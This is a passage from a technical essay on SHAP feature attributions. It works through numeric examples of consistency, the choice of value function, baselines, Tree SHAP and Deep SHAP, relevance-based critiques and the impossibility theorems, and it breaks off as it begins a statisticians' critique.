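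Consistency gives no general guarantee about the magnitudes of SHAP values. Suppose a lender compares every applicant with a reference applicant who has never paid late, and late payments lower each applicant's score by 10 points whichever other features are known. A new model lowers it by only 2 points. All the contributions rise from −10 to −2, so consistency requires that the SHAP value not fall. It rises by 8, but its magnitude shrinks from 10 to 2. If income always adds 5 points in both models, a ranking by average magnitude puts late payments first under the old model and second under the new one. That ranking correctly reflects how much each model relies on the two features, but not because of consistency.

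The marginal value function also limits what consistency can show about a whole dataset. When the same cases serve as background data and as explained inputs, each feature's SHAP values average exactly zero. This is because swapping the explained case and the reference case reverses the sign of the attribution, so the comparisons cancel in pairs. No change to the model can then raise a feature's SHAP values for every case, so consistency cannot establish that the feature has become more important overall.

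Consistency guarantees that the magnitude of a feature's SHAP value won't shrink if none of the feature's contributions is negative in the old model and each is at least as large in the new one. The SHAP value then starts at zero or above and can't fall. The magnitude also can't shrink if the contributions all start at zero or below and none increases.

### Features that reveal each other

The square-root example uses independent features, for which the conditional and marginal value functions agree. When features are correlated, SHAP values computed with the conditional value function can diverge much further from the model's behaviour.

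Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that outputs $y^2$ and does not use its other feature, $x$. In nearly all cases $x$ is 1 and $y$ is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, so the base value is about 2.5. In one very rare case both features are 5, and the prediction is 25. Either feature's value is enough to identify this case, so whichever feature is added first gets all 22.5 points. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 11.25, although $x$ is a dummy feature. If the model changed to $2y^2$, which also does not depend on $x$, the SHAP value of $x$ would double to 22.5.

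The problem also appeared in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, using records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but the other seven also received non-zero attributions under the conditional value function. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical attributions, because every value would then identify a single patient. Counting patients as matches when their values are close avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the threshold chosen for closeness.

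Another of their examples shows that demand monotonicity can fail, meaning that a feature's attribution can fall as its value rises. The model outputs $100x + y$, and three cases are equally common: both features are 1, only $x$ is 1, or only $y$ is 1. The base value is 67.3. For the case $x = 1$, $y = 0$, learning that $y = 0$ reveals that $x = 1$, which raises the expected output by 32.7, to 100. If $x$ is already known, learning that $y = 0$ lowers the expected output by 0.5. The SHAP value of $y$ is the average of these two changes, 16.08.

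When $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, learning $y$ first lowers the expected output to 51, because $x$ might now be 0. Learning $y$ second adds 0.5. The SHAP value of $y$ is −7.92. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 increases the prediction by one point but lowers the attribution of $y$ by 24. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a reader might conclude that the model's output falls as $y$ rises.

The example compares two inputs to one model, but it extends easily to a series of models that rely more and more on $y$. Let the output be $100x + cy$, and let $c$ grow:

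| Points for $y$ ($c$) | Conditional, $y = 0$ | Conditional, $y = 1$ | Marginal, $y = 0$ | Marginal, $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.67 | −8.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.08 | −7.92 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10.83 | −4.17 | −6.67 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0 | −13.33 | 6.67 |

In the conditional columns, the attributions for $y$ are largest in magnitude when the model does not use it. They shrink as the model relies on it more, and at 20 points the attribution for $y = 1$ is exactly zero. Consistency still holds in every column. As $c$ grows, both contributions and the SHAP value fall for $y = 0$ and rise for $y = 1$.

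### Whether credit for indirect influence is a mistake

Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the Shapley axioms still hold for the conditional value function, but they go too far in saying that the axioms have "no natural interpretation" there. The conditional value of a coalition is the best guess at the prediction by someone who knows only those features. Consistency then means that if learning a feature would raise this person's guess by at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whatever else they knew, the feature's credit must not fall. This is a sensible requirement for measuring information, but it isn't about how the model uses the feature.

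*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate over whether to credit a feature that doesn't affect the model's output but predicts one that does. Some regard credit for this indirect influence as a paradox, while others value it as a way to detect proxies, as in redlining, where a lender can discriminate by race while looking only at neighbourhoods.

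In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the right value function depends on the application. Their first example is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using American health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so the marginal version gave it no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the inputs. If the omitted feature were race, such credit could be a warning that the model was using race indirectly, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find proxies.

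Of two further experiments in the paper, one favours marginal SHAP values and the other conditional ones. In the first, the researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is replaced with its average. The experiment still shows that rejected applicants who want to change the model's output should not follow the conditional ranking.

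The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because conditional values also give credit to the dropped genes. A dummy feature, which the model does not use, should sometimes get credit in this setting because the biologist wants to understand the disease, not one particular model. But the researchers also found that training with a different penalty spread the model's weights over correlated genes, after which marginal values reflected the correlations better. Changing the model is therefore an alternative to changing the value function, even for this purpose. Chen, Janizek and their co-authors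 recommend marginal values for most explanations of models.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the compromise. It argues that filling in features from the marginal distribution corresponds to intervening on the model's inputs, whereas conditional averaging makes correlations look like causal effects. It concludes that nobody should use the conditional version when features are correlated. The argument is sound for a reader who wants to know how changing an input would affect the output, but it doesn't apply to the gene experiment, where the question was which features carry information.

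Each choice also has a practical drawback, and Kumar and colleagues call the decision a "catch-22". Conditional values depend on which features someone decides to list. Suppose a hospital adds a second, identical cough column to its records for Model A, which changes nothing about the patient or the predictions. Fever contributes 20 points when it comes before both cough columns and 40 otherwise. It now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its SHAP value rises from 30 to 33.3, while the two cough columns get 13.3 each.

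The marginal version has the opposite weakness, since it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In the $100x + y$ example, it uses the output for $x = 0$, $y = 0$, which isn't in the data. A linear formula gives 0 there, but a neural network could give any value. If it gave 60, the marginal SHAP value of $y$ for the case $x = 1$, $y = 0$ would rise from −0.67 to 9.33, even though no prediction for a real case had changed.

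*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to avoid the choice between marginal and conditional values by splitting the Shapley value so that a user can see both the model's behaviour and the dependence between features. Even without this decomposition, reporting both values would help. For $y = 0$ in $100x + y$, the marginal value is −0.67 and the conditional value is 16.08, so a reader given both can see that nearly all the conditional credit comes from what $y$ reveals about $x$.

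### Comparison with one fixed case

People who want a guarantee about the model as a function can get one by using a single baseline. The contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition is then the change in output as the feature moves from its baseline value $x'_i$ to its explained value $x_i$, with everything else held fixed:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \int_{x'_i}^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

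Suppose the slope is never negative in the old model and is at least as steep everywhere in the new one. Then the magnitude of the SHAP value can't shrink. If the explained value is above the baseline, every contribution is zero or positive and at least as large as before, so by consistency the SHAP value can't fall. If the explained value is below the baseline, the integral runs downward from the baseline, so every contribution, and therefore the SHAP value, is zero or negative and at least as far below zero as before. Sundararajan and Najmi call this slope-based property strong monotonicity, and with a fixed baseline it follows from consistency.

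The proof works because all the comparisons for a feature have the same sign. With several reference cases, it still works if the explained value is above all the reference values or below all of them. That is why the magnitudes in the square-root example grew at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ but not at $x = 2$. The slopes also have to be steeper at the artificial inputs that mix the explained case with the baseline, so checking the model on realistic cases isn't enough.

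The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice changes what the attributions measure. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. Against (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

A feature whose value matches the baseline gets a SHAP value of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's own age focuses the explanation on what the applicant can change. But if a new model penalized age twice as much, the same baseline would hide the increase. The guarantee would still hold, because age would get zero under both models. They also acknowledge that readers must keep the baseline in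 mind to interpret the numbers, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than the others. They then suggest averaging over random baselines, which brings back the cancellation.

Lenders in the United States face this choice when they tell rejected applicants the main reasons for a decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the rejected applicant with applicants who passed, replaces related features in blocks, and averages the results over several references. The paper notes that the Shapley formula doesn't dictate these choices, and it doesn't check whether the mixed applicants are plausible. Because of the averaging, the guarantee about slopes covers a feature only if the rejected applicant is on the same side of every reference, for instance by having more late payments than any of them.

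Replacing features in blocks addresses another weakness of the baseline method, which is that attributions depend on how the features are coded. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) considers a credit model with three features: the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and income. A lender could equally well replace the first count with the total number of late payments. The example explains the prediction for an applicant with no short delays, 40 long ones and an income of 20, against a baseline of zeros. Either the long delays or the income alone would raise the predicted risk from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so each gets about 1/2. After the recoding, the total of 40 is also enough by itself, so all three features get 1/3 and the combined share of late payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Treating the two late-payment features as one player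 gives the group 1/2 under both codings.

### Monotonicity in finance

Guarantees about functions suit finance, because experts often know which way a feature should push the output and regulators expect explanations to match that knowledge. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies such guarantees to models that score the sentiment of financial text. Its baseline is a neutral sentence about a company reporting its results. Since "strong" is more positive than "stable", and "stable" is more positive than the baseline, both words should get positive attributions and "strong" should get the larger one.

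*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) uses three monotonicity axioms for the value function. Individual monotonicity requires a non-negative attribution for a feature that never lowers the value of a coalition. Pairwise monotonicity requires that if one feature always adds at least as much as another in the same model, it gets at least as much credit. Symmetric monotonicity makes the same comparison between feature $i$ in one model and feature $j$ in another. Baseline Shapley values satisfy the first two axioms, but they satisfy symmetric monotonicity only when $i$ and $j$ are the same feature, which is the case consistency covers.

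A portfolio example shows why the comparison fails for different features. Suppose two assets have returns with a variance of 4 each and a correlation of 0.5, and the value of a coalition is the variance of its assets' combined return. If a portfolio holds both assets, each gets 6, because their shared movements add 4 to the total. If it holds only the second asset, that asset gets 4. The first asset in the joint portfolio and the second asset in the single one both add 4 to an empty coalition. With two assets, this is the only comparison the axiom would make between different assets, so it would require equal attributions, but they are 6 and 4. A bank can use the axiom to ask whether an asset's share of the risk has grown between two portfolios, but not to rank one asset in the old portfolio against a different one in the new.

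Chen also points out that conditions on slopes make little sense for risk. If a return follows a standard normal distribution, betting on it (slope 1) is as risky as betting against it (slope −1), and raising the slope from −1 to 0.5 would halve the standard deviation. The axioms for risk therefore have to apply to the value function, as Young's did.

The paper's example with real stocks uses the legitimate kind of comparison. Neural networks predict the daily returns of Google and Tesla from twelve industry factors, and the part of the returns they can't predict counts as a thirteenth feature. The technology factor accounts for a much larger share of Google's risk than of Tesla's, as a financial analyst would expect. Consistency would guarantee that order only if technology contributed at least as much to Google's risk as to Tesla's in all 4,096 coalitions of the other twelve features.

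### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

A user who has chosen a value function may still run software that computes a different one. One version of Tree SHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, fills in absent features using the tree's case counts. According to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), this implicitly assumes that the features used in splits are independent of the others.

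The consequences show up in Filom's two trees, which compute the same function of two features. One splits on $X_2$ first and the other on $X_1$ first, and the training algorithm would find them almost equally good. For 27% of cases, the prediction is 1 and the base value is 1.74. Filom's figures give these attributions for such a case:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on $X_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
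| Tree that splits on $X_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal value function, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two trees rank the features differently because the algorithm correctly estimates the effect of knowing a feature only when that feature is at the root. In the tree that splits on $X_2$ first, the algorithm ignores the information $X_1$ gives about $X_2$, so it estimates an expected output of 1.35 when only $X_1$ is known. The true average among cases with the same value of $X_1$ is 1.57, which is also the estimate from the other tree.

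Suppose a company retrains its model and gets the second tree in place of the first. The attribution of $X_1$ shrinks in magnitude from 0.490 to 0.287, though no prediction changes. It would still shrink if the new tree relied slightly more on $X_1$. *Explainable AI for Trees* correctly states that the algorithm guarantees consistency, because it defines the property in terms of the tree's value function. But the value function changed along with the tree, so the guarantee doesn't cover the comparison the company wants to make.

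Tree SHAP's other version avoids this by taking the values of absent features from a separate background dataset. According to Filom, it was the default by 2023. It slows down as the background dataset grows, and the software's documentation recommends only 100 to 1,000 cases. Because it averages over many references, the attribution of $x = 2$ in the square-root example would fall with this version too.

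Deep SHAP, an approximation for neural networks, has a more serious problem. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its attributions depend on how the network arranges a calculation, because it applies the Shapley formula to one layer at a time and passes the credit backwards. For example, a network might compute the product of three features that all equal 1 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline. If it computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, Deep SHAP first splits the credit equally between $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$, then splits the half for $x_1x_2$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attributions for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

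Unlike the earlier examples, this one is a real violation of consistency. Suppose the old network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ and the new one computes $(x_1x_2)x_3 + 0.2x_1$. Every marginal contribution of $x_1$ rises by 0.2, so its Shapley value rises from 0.33 to 0.53, but Deep SHAP's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

Sarpong and Commey describe Deep SHAP as exact for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which output zero in place of any negative number, as long as there is a single baseline. But the one-unit network used earlier to test DeepLIFT is of this kind, and DeepLIFT, whose rules Deep SHAP adopts, gave cough 6.7 points instead of its Shapley value of 5.

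## What a consistent attribution can hide about the model

Exact SHAP values are always consistent, but they can mislead even when all the features are independent. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their colleagues have published small models in which one feature determines a prediction by itself but gets a SHAP value of zero, while features that make no difference to that prediction get nonzero values.

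### Features that guarantee a prediction

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) bases its critique on logic instead of averages. It defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

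In Model A, only a fever and a cough together guarantee the predicted risk of 80, so both features are relevant for a patient who has both. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the missing cough guarantees a risk of 0, so fever is irrelevant. A patient with neither symptom has two abductive explanations, because the absence of either symptom is enough to guarantee a risk of 0. Both features are then relevant, even though changing only one would leave the risk at 0.

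SHAP already departs from this standard in Model A. For the patient with a fever but no cough, the irrelevant fever gets +10. The departure is minor here because the cough feature still has the larger attribution in magnitude, at −30.

### A relevant feature with a SHAP value of zero

Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the order is reversed. Features $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be 0 or 1, feature $x_3$ can be 0, 1 or 2, and all 12 combinations are equally common. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 7 for one combination with $x_2 = 1$, 4 for one combination with $x_2 = 0$, and 0 for the other four. The model never outputs 7 or 4 when $x_3 = 2$.

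The explained input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 2$, and the prediction is 1. The value of $x_1$ guarantees this prediction, but the other two values together don't, because the output would be 0 if $x_1$ were 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore $x_1$, and the other two features are irrelevant.

The value function gives a different picture:

- With nothing known, the expected output is $(6 \times 1 + 7 + 4)/12 = 17/12$.
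- With only $x_2$ known, the six possible outputs are three 1s, a 7 and two 0s, which average 5/3.
- With only $x_3$ known, they are two 1s and two 0s, which average 1/2.
- With $x_2$ and $x_3$ known, they are a 1 and a 0, which also average 1/2.
- With $x_1$ known, the output is 1, whatever else is known.

The marginal contributions follow by subtraction:

| Feature | Added first (weight 1/3) | Added second (weight 1/6 each) | Added last (weight 1/3) | SHAP value |
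|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −5/12 | −2/3 after $x_2$, +1/2 after $x_3$ | +1/2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | +1/4 | 0 after $x_1$, 0 after $x_3$ | 0 | 1/12 |
| $x_3$ | −11/12 | 0 after $x_1$, −7/6 after $x_2$ | 0 | −1/2 |

The SHAP values add up to −5/12, as local accuracy requires. But $x_1$, the feature that determines the prediction, gets an attribution of zero, and an irrelevant feature gets the attribution with the largest magnitude. The attribution to $x_1$ is zero because its weighted contributions cancel exactly. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ lowers the expected output if outputs of 7 and 4 are still possible, and raises it if $x_3$ has already ruled them out.

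*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) explains how to construct such examples. SHAP values depend on averages over cases that are irrelevant to why the model made this prediction, so choosing the model's outputs for those cases can produce almost any attributions. In the three-feature model, replacing the 7 with a 13 would change the SHAP values to −0.33, 0.25 and −0.83, although $x_1 = 1$ would still guarantee the same prediction. More generally, a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can affect the attributions for realistic ones.

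### What consistency requires in these examples

A simpler family of models shows what consistency does here. It comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. There are two features, and a number $\alpha$ that sets the size of the outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 - 6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1 + 2\alpha$ |
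| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, only $x_1$ is relevant. If all four cases are equally common, the base value is $1 - \alpha$, and the expected output is 1 when only $x_1$ is known and $1 + \alpha$ when only $x_2$ is known. So $x_1$ contributes $\alpha$ when added first and $-\alpha$ when added second, which gives it a SHAP value of 0. $x_2$ contributes $2\alpha$ when added first and 0 when added second, so its SHAP value is $\alpha$.

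Suppose an update raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 2. Switching $x_1$ to 0 would now change the output by 4 instead of 2, so the model has become twice as sensitive to $x_1$ in this case. One of $x_1$'s contributions rose and the other fell, so consistency does not constrain its SHAP value, which stays at 0. For $x_2$, one contribution rose and the other stayed the same, so consistency requires that its SHAP value not fall. It doubles from 1 to 2, although changing $x_2$ still has no effect on the prediction.

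### How general the problem is

The early examples were classifiers with numeric class labels. Critics could object that averaging labels makes little sense, and might also suspect that such models were rare. Létoffé and colleagues addressed both objections in their 2024 paper.

For Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, they proved that examples exist for any number of features above a small minimum:

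- With three or more features, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero SHAP value.
- With any odd number of features from three upwards, a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero.
- With any even number from four upwards, both can happen in the same explanation.
- With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest magnitude of all.

Swapping the classifier's two outputs preserves each of these problems, so they affect predictions of 0 as much as predictions of 1.

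The family with $\alpha$ already provides examples for regression models, but it has only three different outputs. The 2024 paper adds a model with a continuous range of outputs, then one that is also Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the inputs change. Researchers value this property because it helps protect a model against tiny, malicious changes to its input. In the Lipschitz-continuous model, both features range from 0 to 2, and the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. For the input (1, 1), the SHAP values are again 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$. Smoothing the creases in this function with polynomials that keep the same averages gives examples that are differentiable any chosen number of times.

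These theorems prove that the examples exist, but not that training often produces them, so they don't justify the word "pervasively" in the paper's title. A relevant feature gets a SHAP value of exactly zero only when its contributions cancel exactly, and a small change to the model's outputs would disturb that cancellation. But a value close to zero would mislead a reader just as much. Irrelevant features can get credit even when the outputs aren't precisely chosen, as Model A shows.

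*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* reports that for 43 of the 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees, the SHAP software gave an irrelevant feature a larger magnitude than a relevant one. But the trees came from an earlier paper by the same group about SHAP's flaws, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often this happens in models in general.

### Two questions about a prediction

The natural reply is that relevance and SHAP values are answers to different questions. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that is enough to guarantee the prediction. In the three-feature model, learning that $x_3 = 2$ rules out the outputs 7 and 4, which is a good reason to expect a below-average prediction. So $x_3$ deserves negative credit as an answer to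 Kumar and colleagues' question, although it is irrelevant to guaranteeing the prediction.

The critics answer that people don't read SHAP values in this limited way. Létoffé and colleagues point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves interpreted a value of zero as no contribution. The critics therefore call SHAP values misleading whenever a relevant feature gets a value of zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. They don't accept SHAP's role in scientific discoveries, or the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, as a defence. "Rigor cannot be established by popularity", they write, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

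The reply successfully defends the formula, since the SHAP values in these examples are correct averages of correct contributions, but it doesn't justify how people use them. A doctor who sees a value of zero for $x_1$ can easily be misled into concluding that the prediction doesn't depend on $x_1$, which is a serious mistake.

Relevance also has weaknesses, because it is all or nothing. Suppose a score adds 10 points for a fever and 0.1 for a headache. Guaranteeing the exact score requires both features, so both are relevant, even though the headache hardly matters. The critics therefore let the user choose a threshold $\delta$ and treat outputs within $\delta$ of the prediction as the same. If $\delta$ is at least 0.1 but less than 10, the headache becomes irrelevant and the fever stays relevant. Relevance then depends on the user's choice of $\delta$ as well as on the model.

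### Repaired SHAP values

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. Its first proposal, the similarity value function, is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in $S$ keep their values:

$$v_s(S) = P\bigl(f(X) \text{ counts as the same as } f(x) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr).$$

The second is stricter. It asks only whether the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction:

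$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_s(S) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A third version gives a coalition the value 1 if changing its features could change the prediction. It has the same Shapley values as $v_a$.

In the three-feature model, half of all cases have an output of 1. Under the similarity function, adding $x_1$ always raises the probability from 1/2 to 1, and adding the other features never changes it, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 0. Under $v_a$, they are 1, 0 and 0. The paper proves that with $v_a$, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The similarity function does not guarantee this, because it turns every model into a yes-or-no classifier, which can have the same problems as before. However, it produced none of the 43 mismatches in the six decision trees, and the standard SHAP software can estimate it with almost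 no extra computation.

The repair discards information that SHAP users may want, as Model A shows:

| Patient | SHAP: fever, cough | Repaired with $v_a$: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | +30, +30 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Fever, no cough | +10, −30 | 0, 1 |
| Cough, no fever | −30, +10 | 1, 0 |
| Neither | −10, −10 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The repaired values are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushes the risk up or down. They always add up to 1 rather than to a number of risk points. But they also work for models whose outputs are categories that can't be averaged, such as the names of diseases.

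Consistency holds before and after the repair because, as Marques-Silva and colleagues note, Shapley values keep their key properties whatever the value function. But the repair changes what consistency requires of the model. Model B differs from Model A by adding 10 points for a cough. If only identical outputs count as the same, the repaired values for a patient with both symptoms stay at 1/2 each despite the extra 10 points, because guaranteeing the exact prediction still takes both features.

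For a patient with a cough but no fever, the repaired values do change. In Model A, the absence of fever alone guarantees a risk of 0. In Model B, the risk is 10, and guaranteeing it takes both features. The repaired value of fever therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, while its SHAP value stays at −30 because its ordinary contributions are the same in both models. Both methods are consistent, even though only one changes fever's attribution.

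The stricter version is also harder to compute exactly. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proves that the problem is NP-hard even for some classifiers for which fast algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP values. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a program, nuSHAP, that samples random orders of the features. It treats a set of features as sufficient to guarantee the prediction if no case in a sample of data contradicts this. A small or unrepresentative sample can make a set look sufficient when it isn't.

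Across 11 datasets, the average overlap between the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP ranged from 0.84 for a dataset about iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. The overlap measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. According to the 2026 overview, there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but the result for irises contradicts this. The rankings do differ greatly for most of the datasets, but this shows only that the two value functions measure different things. It is evidence against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

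### Equal shares and misleading signs

The critique by Kumar and colleagues does not rely on relevance. One of their examples is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. As in the earlier product of three features, whichever feature comes last gets the whole prediction, so each of the $d$ features has the same SHAP value:

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)}{d}.$$

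The features get equal shares however much their values differ. If two features have values 100 and 1, the prediction is their product, 100, and each feature gets 50. Adding 1 to the first feature would raise the prediction to 101, while adding 1 to the second would double it to 200. The attributions don't show which change would have the larger effect.

Equal shares make more sense for other purposes. A 1% increase in either feature raises the output by 1%, and setting either one to its average reduces the output to zero. The value function hides the difference between 100 and 1. Consistency isn't responsible, since symmetry and local accuracy alone require equal shares.

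Their other example has only one feature, $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. Its average output is

$$E[f(X)] = 2 - E[(X-1)^2] = 2 - 2 = 0.$$

The score peaks at $x = 1$, and moving in either direction lowers it. A person with $x = 1$ gets a score of 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +2. If this person knows that 1 is above the average value of $x$, they might wrongly conclude that a higher $x$ would improve their score.

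In the same model, no interpretation of the SHAP value alone can reveal whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the score. At both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the score is 1 and the SHAP value is +1, but increasing $x$ slightly would raise the score at $x = 0$ and lower it at $x = 2$. With a single feature, local accuracy alone determines the attribution, so every method with that property gives these values.

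### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the problem extends far beyond this example. They consider someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature changed slightly, by at most $\delta$, while the others stayed fixed. The person has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases.

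The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy local accuracy, which the paper calls completeness, and a weak form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal or baseline value function have both properties. SHAP with the conditional value function can violate the linearity requirement when features are correlated.

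There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The background data must sometimes contain values of the feature that lie outside the small neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

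Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the person recognizes each of the two behaviours, taking the worst case over all models that have it. Under these assumptions, any rule based on the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 1/2 for both. No use of the attribution can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof relies on being able to change a model's outputs far from the explained input. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, and the applicant's score is 60. In one model, the score rises with income around the applicant's level, and in another it falls. We can give both models an average score of 40 by adjusting their scores at incomes far from the applicant's. Income then gets an attribution of +20 in both models, so the attribution doesn't show whether earning more would raise the applicant's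 score. The same construction works for any other attribution, including zero.

A consistent method must give income the same attribution in both models, because income's marginal contribution to every coalition is 20 in each. The theorem doesn't cover the repaired SHAP values, which add up to 1 instead of the difference from the average prediction. But those values don't show whether the score rises or falls either, since they are never negative.

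Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem implies that a value near zero can't guarantee this.

### From the worst case to typical models

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often SHAP misleads about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the input and backgrounds they chose, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

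They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive, as a developer might to check whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

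SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods such as gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the explained input, sometimes did much better. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

In the first task, the researchers used a rule that put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. They predicted that raising a feature would help whenever its attribution exceeded some threshold. But in a linear model where the score rises with income, a below-average income gets a negative attribution, even though earning more would help the applicant. Someone who also checked whether the applicant's income was above or below average would avoid this mistake. The researchers chose their rule because published applications use attributions this way, so the result is stronger evidence against common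 practice than against every possible use of SHAP. The theorem covers every rule for interpreting the attribution, so it does not have this limitation.

The paper recommends stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on many changed inputs. For example, a developer might ask whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together.

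Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution method with both completeness and linearity cannot guarantee anything about the model's local behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* misreports this as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist", but SHAP has both.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also proves a theorem about rankings of correlated features. Suppose retraining can produce two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking therefore can't be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that it ranks every pair of features. The paper suggests averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when neither feature clearly leads. The averaged ranking is more stable,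 but it describes the collection of models instead of the one a lender uses.

Sarpong and Commey draw a more modest lesson from such problems, arguing that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the value function and the reference case. A checklist would help readers see what an attribution measures, though it can't change what that is.

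### Statisticians' doubts about the axioms

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether properties designed for cooperative games are suitable for measuring feature importance. They study how much each feature matters for predicting an outcome across a population. Their value function is the error of the best prediction from a given set of features.

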